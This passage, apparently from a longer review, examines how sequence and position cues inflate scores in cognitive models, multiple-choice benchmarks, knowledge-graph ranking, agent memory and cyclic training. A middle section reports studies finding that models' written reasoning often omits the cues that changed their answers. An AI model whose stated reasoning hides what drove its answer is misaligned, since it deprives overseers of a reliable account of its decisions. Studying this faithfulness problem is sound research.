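Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the claim on more experiments. They did not use Centaur itself but trained smaller models on the same transcripts, and several of these predicted choices about as well as Centaur did. They removed information from the prompts in steps and measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing was left:

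R = (ln k − loss with the altered prompt) / (ln k − loss with the full prompt)

With k possible answers, ln k is the loss from giving each the same probability. R is therefore 1 if the change costs nothing and 0 if the model is reduced to guessing. These are the averages for eight models on 27 experiments:

| Prompt | R |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| Without instructions | 0.84 |
| Minimal instructions, vague wording for what people saw and earned | −0.12 |
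| Minimal instructions and earlier choices only | −0.26 |

In their third prompt, Oh and Gobet replaced details with phrases such as "some points" but kept the layout of each trial. They confirmed Liu and Ding's finding that the instructions matter little, and also confirmed that earlier choices were enough to predict the next one on two tasks that Xie and Zhu had studied. On average, though, when the details of the trials were removed, the models did worse than guessing. Oh and Gobet conclude that the models mostly use what the participants saw and were told.

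This rules out the strongest version of the criticism, that the models need only the choice history, but not weaker versions. Win-stay/lose-shift depends on the last outcome as well as the last choice, so hiding the outcomes would disable that strategy as well as any deeper use of the task. A negative R also means that the models were confidently wrong, which can happen when a prompt looks unlike anything in their training. A model trained on bare lists of choices might predict much better from them. None of these prompts removes only the earlier choices, the change that lowered Centaur's performance in Xie and Zhu's tests.

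Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier trials in two experiments. In one, people picked the odd one out of three objects, and the trials were unrelated. Shuffling hardly changed the models' predictions, so the models were not relying on the most recent answers. In the other, people chose between amounts of money at different times, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Shuffling changed the predictions considerably, as it should for a good model of the task, but it would also do so for a model that used the order as a shortcut.

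Centaur's makers did not respond when Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's results for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Their original paper does include a relevant test, which they call much stronger than predicting the next choice. They had Centaur play through three kinds of experiment with its own earlier choices in the transcript instead of a person's. In a task where players choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. It also explored the less familiar option about as much as people did. Centaur could not have achieved this by copying a real person's habits, because the transcript contained no person's choices. But the test covered only three of 160 tasks, and it reveals little about how much Centaur used those habits when they were available.

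### When the cue is worth using

These models can all be defended on the grounds that the patterns they use are real. Electricity prices stay high for hours, tourists upload their photographs in groups, and people repeat themselves. A weather forecaster can reasonably take this morning's rain into account for the same reason. The title of *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) classes drifting data streams as time series, for which the last value is a natural starting point for a forecast.

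Žliobaitė and colleagues agree that a model should use earlier labels when it has them, because they are part of the evidence. They show how to add the last label to a model that looks only at the current inputs, on the assumption that the last label affects those inputs only through the current one. The model's probability for each label is multiplied by

P(label | last label) / P(label)

and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a model of electricity prices gives "up" a probability of 60% from the inputs alone, but the last label was "down". On this record, "up" follows "down" 13% of the time and makes up 42% of all labels, so its factor is 0.13/0.42 = 0.31. The factor for "down" is 0.87/0.58 = 1.5. Multiplying gives 0.19 for "up" and 0.60 for "down", and after rescaling the probability of "up" is only 24%.

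Bifet and colleagues had tried a simpler method, giving the model the last label as an extra input. On both the electricity and the forest data, decision trees with this input did better than the last-label rule and much better than ordinary stream classifiers. The earlier labels and the other inputs evidently contain different information, and a model explicitly given both can outperform one that has learned the label pattern only incidentally.

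A model can use this cue only if the true labels arrive soon enough. An electricity trader knows the last half-hour's price when predicting the next. A photo site may receive labels for most of its pictures weeks late or never, in which case a model that relied on the previous picture's label would lose its advantage. Bifet and colleagues point out that their method can use older labels when the newest are late, but it will help less as the link between those labels and the one being predicted weakens.

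The defence works when researchers present a score as a forecast under the same conditions. A model that predicts the next electricity label correctly 85% of the time has that accuracy, however it achieves it. The defence fails when researchers treat the score as evidence of another ability, as they did with detecting drift in the electricity experiments and learning new material quickly in the photo streams. The last-label rule scores well in both cases without either ability, so a high score is not enough to show that a model has them.

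The same distinction applies to Centaur. A good prediction of someone's next choice is useful even if it comes mostly from their last ten choices. Oh and Gobet suggest using such models to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment, so that psychologists can compare a theory's success with that estimate. But if nobody has run an experiment yet, there are no earlier choices to give the model. Centaur's accuracy at predicting the next choice in a real person's transcript could therefore considerably overestimate how well it would predict people's behavior in a new experiment.

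## Language model tests in which the right answer keeps its place

The transcripts given to Centaur contain a person's earlier choices, and prompts used to test language models often contain earlier answers too. A common kind begins with a few worked examples, each with a question, its options and the right answer, and ends with the test question. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, but the examples give it the same information as past trials with feedback. If the example answers are all A, the model can continue the pattern and answer A without using the test question.

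After five examples whose correct answer is A, it is reasonable for a model to answer A again. If the four options were in random order, all five examples would have the same letter in only one of 256 prompts on average, so five As are good evidence that the tester did not shuffle the options. But an answer based on that pattern does not show whether the model has any knowledge of the subject.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used such a pattern to test whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. They reordered the options so that the right answer in every worked example was A, then asked questions whose right answer could be under another letter. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) summarises this line of work, reporting that cues influenced the answers of models of that period, such as GPT-3.5, but that the models' written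 reasoning did not mention the cues.

### Examples that all have the same answer

Questions with no real answer give the clearest measure of how well models can follow the pattern. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) made 1,000 four-option questions out of random words and picked a "right" answer to each at random. They tested 13 open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, putting five worked examples of the same kind before each question. With the right answers in random positions, every model scored around 25%. They then put the right answer in the same position in all the examples and the question, testing each of the four positions in turn. Every model now averaged at least 40%, and some had a median above 95%.

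Position bias can't explain these averages. Suppose a model ignores the examples and picks A, B, C and D at fixed rates. In the version where A is always right, its score is its rate for A, and likewise for the other letters. The four rates add up to 100%, so its average over the four versions is exactly 25%, and any higher average must come from the examples.

GPT-OSS used the pattern explicitly, referring to the answers to the other questions in its written reasoning. Qwen3-8B consistently scored above 50% without mentioning them, while Gemma-3-27b had a median of about 50% and only occasionally scored high. When Nowak and colleagues replaced the letters with dashes and asked the models to write out the chosen answer in full, eight of the 13 models averaged about 25%. Writing out the answer made more difference than removing the letters, perhaps because a single letter is easy to copy from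 the examples.

The pattern can also mislead testers who check whether a model is consistent. If they move the right answer to the same new position in both the question and the examples, a model that only copies the position from the examples will be right every time and look reliable.

On real questions, the pattern competes with what the model knows. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*, borrowed a design from research on infants. A baby who has found a toy under box A several times will often reach for box A again, even after watching someone put the toy under box B. Han and colleagues cut questions down to two options, put the right answer at A in every worked example, and put it at B in the test question. These are the scores with 25 examples:

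| Model | Arithmetic: ordinary examples | Arithmetic: all A | Common sense: ordinary examples | Common sense: all A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b | 36% | 6% | 92% | 62% |
| Llama3-70b | 28% | 24% | 92% | 90% |
| Qwen1.5-7b | 86% | 92% | 98% | 96% |
| Qwen1.5-72b | 50% | 28% | 94% | 92% |

Han and colleagues conclude that more examples and smaller models make the error worse. Llama3-8b's common sense results fit the conclusion about examples, since its loss grew from 12 points with three examples to 30 points with 25. On arithmetic, its loss shrank from 40 points to 30. The arithmetic loss appears to grow only because they report it as a share of the original score, which was lower with 25 examples.

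On arithmetic, Llama3-70b scored 28% with ordinary examples, although guessing between two options should score 50%. Something other than hard questions must have lowered that score, such as answers that the scoring program could not read. Position bias may also have affected the arithmetic results, because the all-A condition always had the test answer at B. A model that favoured B would do better in that condition, which might be why Qwen1.5-7b rose from 64% to 88% with three examples. Putting the test answer at B after examples with mixed answers would show how much of the change came from the examples.

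### A pattern or a list of allowed answers

When every example has the answer A, B never appears as an answer. The model might therefore choose A because A seems to be the only answer allowed, not because it is continuing a series. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, found evidence for this in six small models without chat training. Each prompt had eight examples labelled "dog" or "cat", followed by a description of a dog. When the labels were balanced, the largest model, Qwen3-8B, preferred "dog" to "cat" 86% of the time. It did so 42% of the time when seven of the eight examples were labelled "cat", and never when all eight were. The other five models preferred "dog" between 51% and 70% of the time with balanced labels, and at most 12% of the time when every label was "cat".

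Removing the last "dog" label lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 42 points, almost as much as removing the three before it. Liu then replaced the labels with five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex", in shuffled order. Four models put between 42% and 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu concludes that the models treat the labels in the examples as a complete list of possible answers.

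Liu estimated what Llama-3.2-1B would answer if it stopped at each of its 16 layers of processing. Around layers 9 to 11, the estimated answer was almost always "dog", whatever the labels, so the models had not simply failed to recognise the dog. By layer 14, the answer was never "dog" if all the examples had been labelled "cat". In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, chat training and a chat-style prompt weakened the effect, but a gap of 18 points remained.

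These comparisons change how often each label appears, so they can't show how much the order matters. An alternating series such as ABABABAB would be a better test, because A and B are equally common and a model can gain from the pattern only by using the order. Presenting the same examples in two blocks (AAAABBBB) would show whether the model gives more weight to recent answers.

### Whether models admit using the cue

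Chua and Evans tested a similar cue on models trained to reason at length before answering. They put a black square next to the right answer in each worked example, and next to an option that might be wrong in the test question. A model could learn from the examples to choose the marked option, just as it could learn to choose a fixed position. They examined only questions where the model switched to the marked option, and used a second model to judge whether the first model's written reasoning acknowledged the square's influence.

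Gemini's reasoning model acknowledged the cue in 35% of those cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 25% and Qwen's reasoning model in 17%. The best non-reasoning model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so in 3%. When the cue was an explicit statement that a Stanford professor favoured some answer, the three reasoning models acknowledged it more often (68%, 59% and 47% respectively). A regularity across examples may be harder to put into words than an opinion already stated in the prompt.

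The seven kinds of cue that Chua and Evans tried typically made the reasoning models switch their answers on 10 to 30% of questions, though some cues had little effect on some models. Models also change their answers on 1 to 5% of questions for no particular reason, so a few of the switches where the model didn't acknowledge the cue may have had nothing to do with it.

The choice of judge can matter even more. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports how often newer reasoning models acknowledged five kinds of written hint, none of which used position. With the model Sonnet as judge, the rates ranged from 35.5% to 79.4%. For hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with someone, the rate was 53.9% with Sonnet as judge and 97.3% with a second scoring method. Exact rates from a single judge, including those for the black square, are therefore uncertain. The gap between 3% and 17% or more is better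 evidence, since the same kind of judge assessed both groups of models.

### Answer files with a fixed position

A pattern like Turpin's can also get into a test by accident. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* that the file for GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of very hard science questions, always has the right answer in the first answer column. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluation is All You Need* that the official dataset does not fix the position of the right answer. Both can be true if the columns only separate right answers from wrong ones and the testing software decides the order in which to present them. Some programs keep the column order, so the right answer is always A.

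Zhu and colleagues measured how this default affects the scores of four DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. With every right answer at A, the models scored between 40.3% and 67.4%, averaged over 64 attempts at each question. Moving the right answers to B, C or D, or to random positions, usually changed the score by more than five points, and A gave the best results. Repeating a run with identical settings changed the score by at most 0.7 points. As with llama-30B on MMLU, a preference for the first option would be enough to raise the score. A developer who keeps the default could therefore report a score several points higher than a rival who shuffles the options.

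Xu and colleagues showed people GPQA questions without shuffling the options, and Option 1 was always correct. People chose Option 1 on 38.2% of these questions, compared with 20.9% on the other datasets. The first figure is also their accuracy on GPQA, so the comparison can't separate knowledge from a preference for the first option. People probably did not learn the pattern, because each person answered only about 18 questions drawn from nine datasets, with an average of fewer than two from GPQA.

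Whether a fixed answer position matters can also depend on the scoring method. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and its original multiple-choice version pairs one right answer with four or five wrong ones. As *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* explains, the test's creators first scored it by calculating the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. The model never saw a list, so the order made no difference. Later users began to show all the options together and ask the model to choose.

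Rows from the test in *portallib tasks*, a collection on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, list the right answer first. In one row, the right answer, "Artists take inspiration from different sources", comes before three claims about drugs. If a tester prints rows like these without shuffling the answers, the right answer will always be A. Adding worked examples from the same rows would recreate Turpin's experiment.

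TruthfulQA may have a different shortcut, in the wording of its options. Several wrong answers may be paraphrases of one another, so a model can do well by picking the odd one out. A new version, made to remove this shortcut, has two options per question, and nearly all models scored higher on it. This was taken as a sign that the extra options had not been helping the models, but the evidence is weak because guessing scores 50% with two options and at most 20% with five or six.

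### Ties in a ranking

The order of the answers can raise a model's score even if the model is never given that order. A knowledge graph is a database of facts such as "Paris, capital of, France". To test whether a model can fill in missing facts, researchers hide one part of a fact, have the model score every possible replacement and note the rank of the right one. They usually summarize the results with the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1/rank, which is 1 for a model that always ranks the right answer first.

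When several candidates have the same score, many sorting programs leave them in their original order. If a researcher puts the right answer at the top of the list before sorting, it ranks above every candidate it ties with. Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2019), in *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, point out that a model that gives every candidate the same score would then get a perfect result.

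Suppose the right answer ties with nine others for the best score. It counts as 1 if it starts at the top of the list and 0.1 if it starts at the bottom. In a random position, it averages (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10)/10, or 0.29. Sun and colleagues compared the three placements on a standard dataset, with these results for MRR:

| Method | Right answer first | Random position | Right answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
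| CapsE | 0.511 | 0.150 | 0.134 |
| ConvKB | 0.407 | 0.243 | 0.130 |
| RotatE | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

CapsE and ConvKB had seemed better than RotatE because their evaluations put the right answer first in the list of candidates. When it was placed at random, both did worse than RotatE. On average, 197 wrong candidates tied exactly with the right answer in CapsE and 125 in ConvKB. About nine-tenths of the units in these networks output zero, so many different facts got the same score. An honest researcher could miss this, because the advantage comes from a line of code in the scoring program and from ties that an average score doesn't show.

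Sun and colleagues recommend placing the right answer at random. Always placing it last would also remove the advantage, but it would count every tie as an error, including ties the model would get right by chance in real use.

### Telling a biased model from a biased key

A model may often pick the same position because it is biased or because the right answer is often there. *PageRecall* (2026) reports that a system chose the last of four options on 22 of 50 questions about scientific papers, and attributes this to position bias, assuming that the right answers were spread about evenly. After a correction that compared answers across rearranged options, the system got 46 questions right and still chose the last option 20 times. At most four of those choices were wrong, so the last option was right at least 16 times, compared with the 12 or 13 expected from an even spread. Part of the apparent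 bias therefore came from the uneven answer key.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) describes a similar correction for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to pick the best of several proposed answers to questions about videos. On a simple measure, the model appeared to avoid option A (−1.20). After adjusting for the answers on offer, the figure was +0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Weaker models favoured earlier options more clearly. The paper concludes that position bias in the strongest models has narrowed but not disappeared.

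One way to separate a model's preference for a position from clues in the wording of the options is to put the right answer in each position in turn. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) did this with 400 legal questions and three models, and hid the question text. If a model chooses by position alone, its four accuracies must add up to 100%, as with the nonsense questions. A larger total means that the wording of the options contains clues to the right answer. Sonnet favoured the last option whichever labels the options had, though the labels changed how strongly. Labels also affect where models put the right answer when they write the questions. Tang and colleagues found that removing the letters made many models more likely to put it first.

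### Agents that remember earlier tasks

Most language model tests clear the model's memory after each question. Some newer tests let an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, keep notes from one task to the next. The notes may describe what the agent tried, whether it succeeded and what to do next time. Earlier tasks then affect how the agent handles later ones, so the score can depend on their order.

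In *LifeMem* (2026), an agent did better when tasks of the same kind came together than when they came in random order. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 44.13 in grouped order and 39.63 in random order. With DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, it scored 48.02 and 44.34. When new notes were held back until there were five from the same kind of task, the agent recovered 45% of the loss from random order with GPT-4o-mini and 65% with DeepSeek-v3.2-exp. The grouped order is a block design and has the same ambiguity as in other tests. The agent may learn a method better without interruptions, or its latest notes may just fit the next task.

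*Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) reports an agent's success rate on 600 simulated household tasks in four shuffled orders. The rate ranged from 57.5% to 63.8%, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points. Some of this variation may be due to chance, which could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.0 points if the tasks were independent. Several runs in the same order would have shown how much the rate varies when the order doesn't change.

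*Delivered, Not Used* (2026) has the opposite design, with four runs of each configuration on 500 programming tasks in a single order. The order was chosen to put tasks with useful lessons before related tasks in other software projects. It did so for 55 of 66 pairs, whereas a random order would do so for about 33. The chosen order is sensible for studying how an agent uses its memory, but the results may overestimate how much memory would help when tasks arrive in random order.

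The order of training tasks can affect an agent's test score even if the agent stops taking notes before the test. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) trained agents on the same tasks in different orders, froze their notes and gave them all the same programming test. Under two existing methods, scores varied noticeably with the order, perhaps because each update to the notes reflected only the latest task. A filter that rejected some updates raised the scores and reduced the variation.

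Using notes from earlier tasks is a legitimate skill if the test is meant to measure learning. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) treats it as a distinct ability and gives the agent a separate phase in which to acquire it. An agent that works out how to run a project's tests and does so again in the next task has learned what a programmer would learn, while one that notes that the last six answers were A has only learned about the test. Both will score higher on the next item, so the score has to come from items where knowing the positions of earlier answers doesn't help.

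*SEA-Eval* (2026) gives an agent the same task three times and then two variants with different details. Remembering the exact steps should help with the repeats, but only a more general method should help with the variants. Other sequences put unrelated tasks in between to test whether the agent forgets what it learned.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, go further with a set of simulated trading tasks. The agent learns from five tasks, and they then freeze its notes and test it on new ones. They make two comparisons:

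gain from learning = score with the notes − score of an agent that never took notes

effect of the notes = score with the notes − score of the same agent without access to them

The first shows whether the agent improved and the second whether the notes were responsible. Here are the results for four methods, where higher is better and 0 means no difference:

| Method | Gain on similar new tasks | Gain on altered new tasks | Effect of the notes |
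|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | 1.60 | 0.54 | 1.24 |
| Trace2Skill | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| SkillOpt | 0.76 | −0.27 | −0.03 |
| SkillGrad | 0.56 | −0.38 | 0.01 |

The evidence of having learned a method is strongest for SkillBoost, which kept part of its gain when the task changed and lost most of it without the notes. SkillOpt did almost as well as Trace2Skill on similar tasks, but on altered tasks it did worse than an agent without notes. Removing its notes made almost no difference overall.

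Notes can also do harm. In *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), one agent did better with carried-over experience than without it in 19 of 20 task sequences at the test's first level. At the second level, it did better in eight of 24 and worse in 13, a difference that would be hidden by averaging the two levels.

Testing an agent on new tasks doesn't remove the effect of the order in which it learned the earlier ones. When Lin and colleagues presented the same learning tasks in three orders, a different method ranked first each time.

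## Training on documents in a fixed, repeating order

An agent's notes are a separate record that a tester can freeze or remove, but a model that learns through training stores everything it learns in the same weights. Training on later items can overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones.

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss on an article works like Centaur's: the higher the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, the lower the loss. In a gradient step, the training program works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The list of these responses is the gradient, written ∇L. The program then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If θ stands for the weights and η for the step size, a step on article A gives

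θ′ = θ − η ∇L_A(θ)

The same step changes the loss on every other article. For a small step, the loss on article B becomes

L_B(θ′) ≈ L_B(θ) − η ∇L_A · ∇L_B

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product on the right is positive, and training on A also helps with B. If the product is negative, training on A makes the model worse at B. Enough such steps can undo earlier learning, an effect researchers call catastrophic interference.

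Language models still forget what they learned from one source while training on another. In *Task Vector Descent*, Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained models on several consecutive batches from one source, such as one subject area, before moving to another. Longer runs on one source sharpened the conflict between learning it and remembering the others. Keeping only part of the weight change after each source often improved the average result.

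### A hundred news articles

In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues studied training on items that repeat in the same order. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, and news articles from a collection outside Pythia's original training data. They usually cut each article to its first 256 tokens, took ten gradient steps on it alone, and moved on to the next. After each article, they measured the loss on all the articles.

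In their main experiment, a model with a billion parameters trained on 100 articles five times in the same order. During the second pass, the loss on article 1 fell while the model trained on it and then rose, as expected. But the loss peaked around article 60 and began to fall again. By the time article 1 returned, the model had recovered from more than half of its forgetting. The other articles showed the same pattern, which the team calls anticipatory recovery. No two articles appeared in the same prompt, so the model could only have stored the order in its weights.

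As a control, the team kept article 1 in first place and reshuffled the other 99 on every pass. The loss on article 1 now rose until the article returned. Article 1 came back after the same number of steps in both conditions, so the model was responding to which articles came just before it. It was not tracking how much of the cycle had passed, as the pigeons that switched colours too early seem to have done. In a test with 25 articles, the team fixed only the first and last and shuffled the 23 between them, and the loss on article 1 still showed some recovery.

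### The recovery score

To compare models, Yang and colleagues defined a recovery score for pass n:

RS(n) = (l_max(n) − l_before(n)) / (l_max(n) − l_after(n − 1))

Here l_max(n) is the highest loss on an article between its nth turn and its next one, l_before(n) is the loss just before that next turn, and l_after(n − 1) is the loss just after the nth turn. Each is an average over the articles. Suppose the loss is 1.0 just after training on an article, climbs to 2.0, and falls to 1.6 before the article returns. The score is then 0.4/1.0 = 0.4. If the loss only climbs, the score is 0.

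The score can mislead when a model starts from random weights, so the team left those cases out. Such a model has so much to learn that training on any article may help it predict all the others, and the loss can fall throughout the pass.

Several changes made the effect stronger or weaker:

| Change | Effect on recovery |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Stronger, with a sharp rise between 160 million and 410 million parameters |
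| Narrower or shallower model, trained from scratch | Not noticeable below a width of 512 or a depth of 8 layers |
| More steps per article | Generally stronger; absent with one step at the usual step size, slight with one step ten times as large |
| Longer excerpts | Weaker, unless the model also takes more steps |
| Adam, a more powerful optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps) | Stronger |
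| Freezing some of the layers | Weaker |
| Hiding up to 30% of the tokens, or shifting the excerpt by up to 128 tokens | Weaker, but still clear |
| Cycles of 10 to 200 articles | Clear at every length |

The team attributes recovery to how well the model fits each article before moving on. This weakens their claim that the effect is "emergent", appearing only in models above a certain size. They used the same step size for every Pythia model, so the smallest one may have shown less recovery because ten steps were too few for it to fit an article. The effect also appeared in GPT-2 and in several image models, including one that does not use the transformer design that language models use.

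### Why the loss falls early

The loss on article 1 will fall during training on article 100 if the two gradients point in similar directions. The team had put the articles in random order, so neighbouring articles had no special connection at the start, and training must have created one.

Yang and colleagues built a small simulation to show how the loss on an item can start falling before the item comes round again. Each of 25 items is a random list of numbers, which a slowly changing matrix maps to a point. A second set of weights changes quickly and jumps to the point for the current item. The loss on an item depends on the distance between its point and these fast weights. When item 2 arrives, the fast weights are still at item 1's point, so the update to the matrix pulls item 2's point towards it. After many passes, neighbouring items have neighbouring points, and because item 1 follows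 item 25, the points form a ring. As the fast weights go round the ring, they move away from item 1's point and then approach it from the other side, so the loss on item 1 rises and then falls.

The real model showed a similar shape. Its last-layer weights traced a helix, with one turn per pass, when plotted along the three main directions in which they varied. Shortly before an article came up again, the weights were moving back towards where they had been when the model last trained on it.

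Evidence from reversed order suggests that this happens because the model forms similar representations of articles that are adjacent in the schedule, rather than because it predicts which article comes next. If the model had learned that B comes after A, training on A should prepare it for B, but not the reverse. When the team reversed parts of the sequence, training on an article helped with the one before it almost as much as with the one after it. They also took a model after four passes, trained it further on one article at a time, and measured the change in loss on every other article. The results were roughly symmetric. The formula for the loss on B implies this symmetry, since ∇L_A · ∇L_B is the same whichever article comes first.

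A standard expansion, which LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, uses to explain order effects, suggests how gradients could become aligned. After a step on A, the gradient for B is

∇L_B(θ′) ≈ ∇L_B(θ) − η H_B ∇L_A

When a step on B follows a step on A, it includes a small extra movement, η² H_B ∇L_A, where H_B describes how B's gradient changes as the weights move. This movement is in the direction that makes B's gradient more like the one just used for A. These movements can add up if B follows A on every pass, but they largely cancel if the order changes each time, because a different document then follows A.

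*Is your LLM a Sequence Model on the Training History?*, a follow-up to the work on cycles, also reports that training pushes the gradients of neighbouring classes towards alignment. It extends the effect to pre-training, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, using data that arrive in bursts of one class at a time. The models gained a substantial part of the advantage that a system could get by explicitly learning the order of the classes.

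In one of its experiments, the models anticipated the next class even when it depended on the previous two. Suppose the order includes both A, B, C and E, B, D. If, as in the simple explanation, B had only become similar to its neighbours, training on B would help equally with C and D. The weights must therefore have kept some trace of the class before B. This is closer to prediction than the results with news articles, although the trace could be a leftover change in the weights rather than a learned rule about the order.

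### What a score before each return measures

Like online accuracy, online loss tests a model on each item just before training on it. Yang and colleagues compared the two schedules in this way, using 100 articles of up to 512 tokens. These are the averages over passes 2 to 5:

| Parameters | Fixed cycle | Reshuffled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.09 | 1.34 | 0.25 |
| 1 billion | 1.03 | 1.51 | 0.48 |
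| 1.4 billion | 1.14 | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| 2.8 billion | 1.34 | 1.79 | 0.45 |

For the billion-parameter model, a loss of 1.03 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 36%, and a loss of 1.51 means 22%. Both schedules used the same articles and the same number of steps. The average gap between repeats of an article was also the same, at 100 articles, so longer gaps can't explain the higher losses in the reshuffled condition.

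The team sees practical promise in the fixed cycle because an agent that keeps learning needs to do well on its next task. That is reasonable if the agent's tasks recur in the same order. However, the score reflects the schedule as well as what the model has learned, because the model is tested on each article when the training order has just brought the weights back towards it. If it had been tested on article 1 forty articles earlier, its score would have been near its worst.

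The table shows how this could mislead someone comparing models. The 410-million model on the reshuffled schedule and the 2.8-billion model on the fixed one both score 1.34, so they look equally good, but the smaller model does clearly better when both use the same schedule. All the test articles were also training articles, so the scores measure memory for those articles and not skill with new ones. The team chose this setup because they wanted to study memory.

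Baumann and colleagues used a measure that avoids most of the problem. After training the model on each source, they tested it on new text from every source and averaged the results, so the source that came next counted no more than any other.

Ordinary reshuffled training can also distort a loss measured this way. In *The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon*, Liu and Ma (2024) examined a pattern many practitioners had noticed, in which the training loss drops sharply at the start of each pass and then climbs until the next. They reproduced it with small language models. The pattern almost vanished when they kept the order fixed, and disappeared completely when they drew every batch at random from the whole dataset. In a simpler optimisation problem, reversing the order on each pass made it larger.

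All of these results are consistent with the loss on an item depending on how long ago the model last saw it. With N items and a new random order on each pass, the item in position s last appeared about N/2 + s items ago on average. That gap grows from half a pass at the beginning to one and a half at the end, so the model has had longer to forget the later items. In a fixed order, the gap is always N. With random draws from the whole dataset, the average gap doesn't depend on position, and with reversal it grows from almost nothing to almost 2N. Liu and Ma found that the optimiser's settings also affect the size of the pattern, so the gap is probably not the whole explanation. Still, a loss that rises within a pass doesn't necessarily mean that the model is getting worse.

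### Distance from ordinary training

The news experiments used models of at most 2.8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models, and usually trained them for ten steps in a row on a single short excerpt. Language models normally train on most documents for only one step, in a batch with many others. The recovery disappeared with a single step of the usual size. The team also ran most of its variations in only one setting. Training in bursts is closer to ordinary pre-training, but it still depends on a predictable order that shuffling would remove.

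Some developers may have reasons to use a fixed order. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) describes global shuffling as standard when a model trains on the same data several times, but proposes repeating the data in the same order. Each item would then return after a fixed interval, long enough for the model to have started forgetting it. Anticipatory recovery might be negligible with such long cycles and so few steps per item, but developers would need to check this before comparing the training loss with a shuffled run's.

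Theory gives little reason to expect a fixed cycle to improve memory in general. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, studied simple linear models that meet T tasks in a cycle. After k steps, with d inputs, forgetting is at most

T² × min(1/√k, d/k)

For 100 tasks, T² is 10,000, so the bound becomes small only after a very long time. The bound for random order does not have the factor T². *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) proves that random order also limits forgetting when no task is repeated. These are upper limits, so they don't prove that a cycle causes more forgetting than random order. They also don't conflict with the results for news articles, because they concern forgetting across the earlier tasks, whereas online loss counts only the task about to return.

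A fixed order can also improve performance on new items. LeDoux trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 9,973, using 0.3% of the possible pairs. With one random order repeated on every pass, it was right on 99.5% of unseen pairs after 659 passes. With a new order on each pass, it was right on only 0.30% after 5,000 passes. Anticipation of returning items can't explain this gain, because the test pairs never appeared in training.

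LeDoux tried the fixed order from six random starting points and it worked every time, but ran the reshuffled version only once. When training covered about a quarter of the pairs in a smaller version of the task, both methods succeeded and the fixed order was only about 20% faster. Fixing the order also kept the same 256 examples together in each batch on every pass through the data. Shuffling the batches without changing their contents would show whether the sequence itself mattered.

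In another condition, LeDoux sorted the examples by correct answer. Accuracy stayed at chance even on the training pairs, but the loss fell from 9.22 to 7.36, as if the model had narrowed 9,973 possible answers to about 1,570. LeDoux attributes this drop to the order reorganising the model's output layer. If the loss was measured on each batch as it arrived, a sequence cue could also explain the drop. Each batch covered only eight or nine consecutive answers, and the next batch continued from there, so a model could lower its loss by favouring answers close to the latest ones without learning to add.

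## Training in stages and from easy to hard

Developers rarely repeat their data in a fixed cycle, but they often train a language model in stages. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) gives the example of OLMo 2, an open model that went through a long first stage and then a shorter one with more text from high-quality sources. Shuffling the data within each stage doesn't change the order of the stages. If the weights keep a trace of the stage in which the model learned something, that trace could become a sequence cue.

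### Telling early names from late ones

In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger replaced each name in facts about historical people with a random string such as "sjdhf", which could not have appeared in the model's earlier training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on six sets of roughly 2,600 names, one set after another, with five passes through each. They then asked about each name in a form not used in training, such as what "sjdhf" means, and recorded the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer.

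Although the averages for the six sets form a line in training order, the values for single names overlap a great deal. To find out whether one can tell when the model learned a particular name, the team used linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each activation h by a weight w, adds up the results and answers "late" if

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b > 0

where b is a constant that sets the threshold. The probe learned its weights from 80% of the names in two of the sets. The team tested it on the other 20%, so it could not succeed by memorising names.

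Probes distinguished names in the first set from names in the last with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart, especially early ones. The effect also appeared with a single pass through each set and in several other models, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

The team then trained the model on one of the six sets again, as a seventh stage. That set's average moved to the "most recent" end of the line, so the trace seems to reflect when a name last appeared in training rather than when it first appeared. Training on a set for fifteen passes instead of five also pushed its average further towards the recent end.

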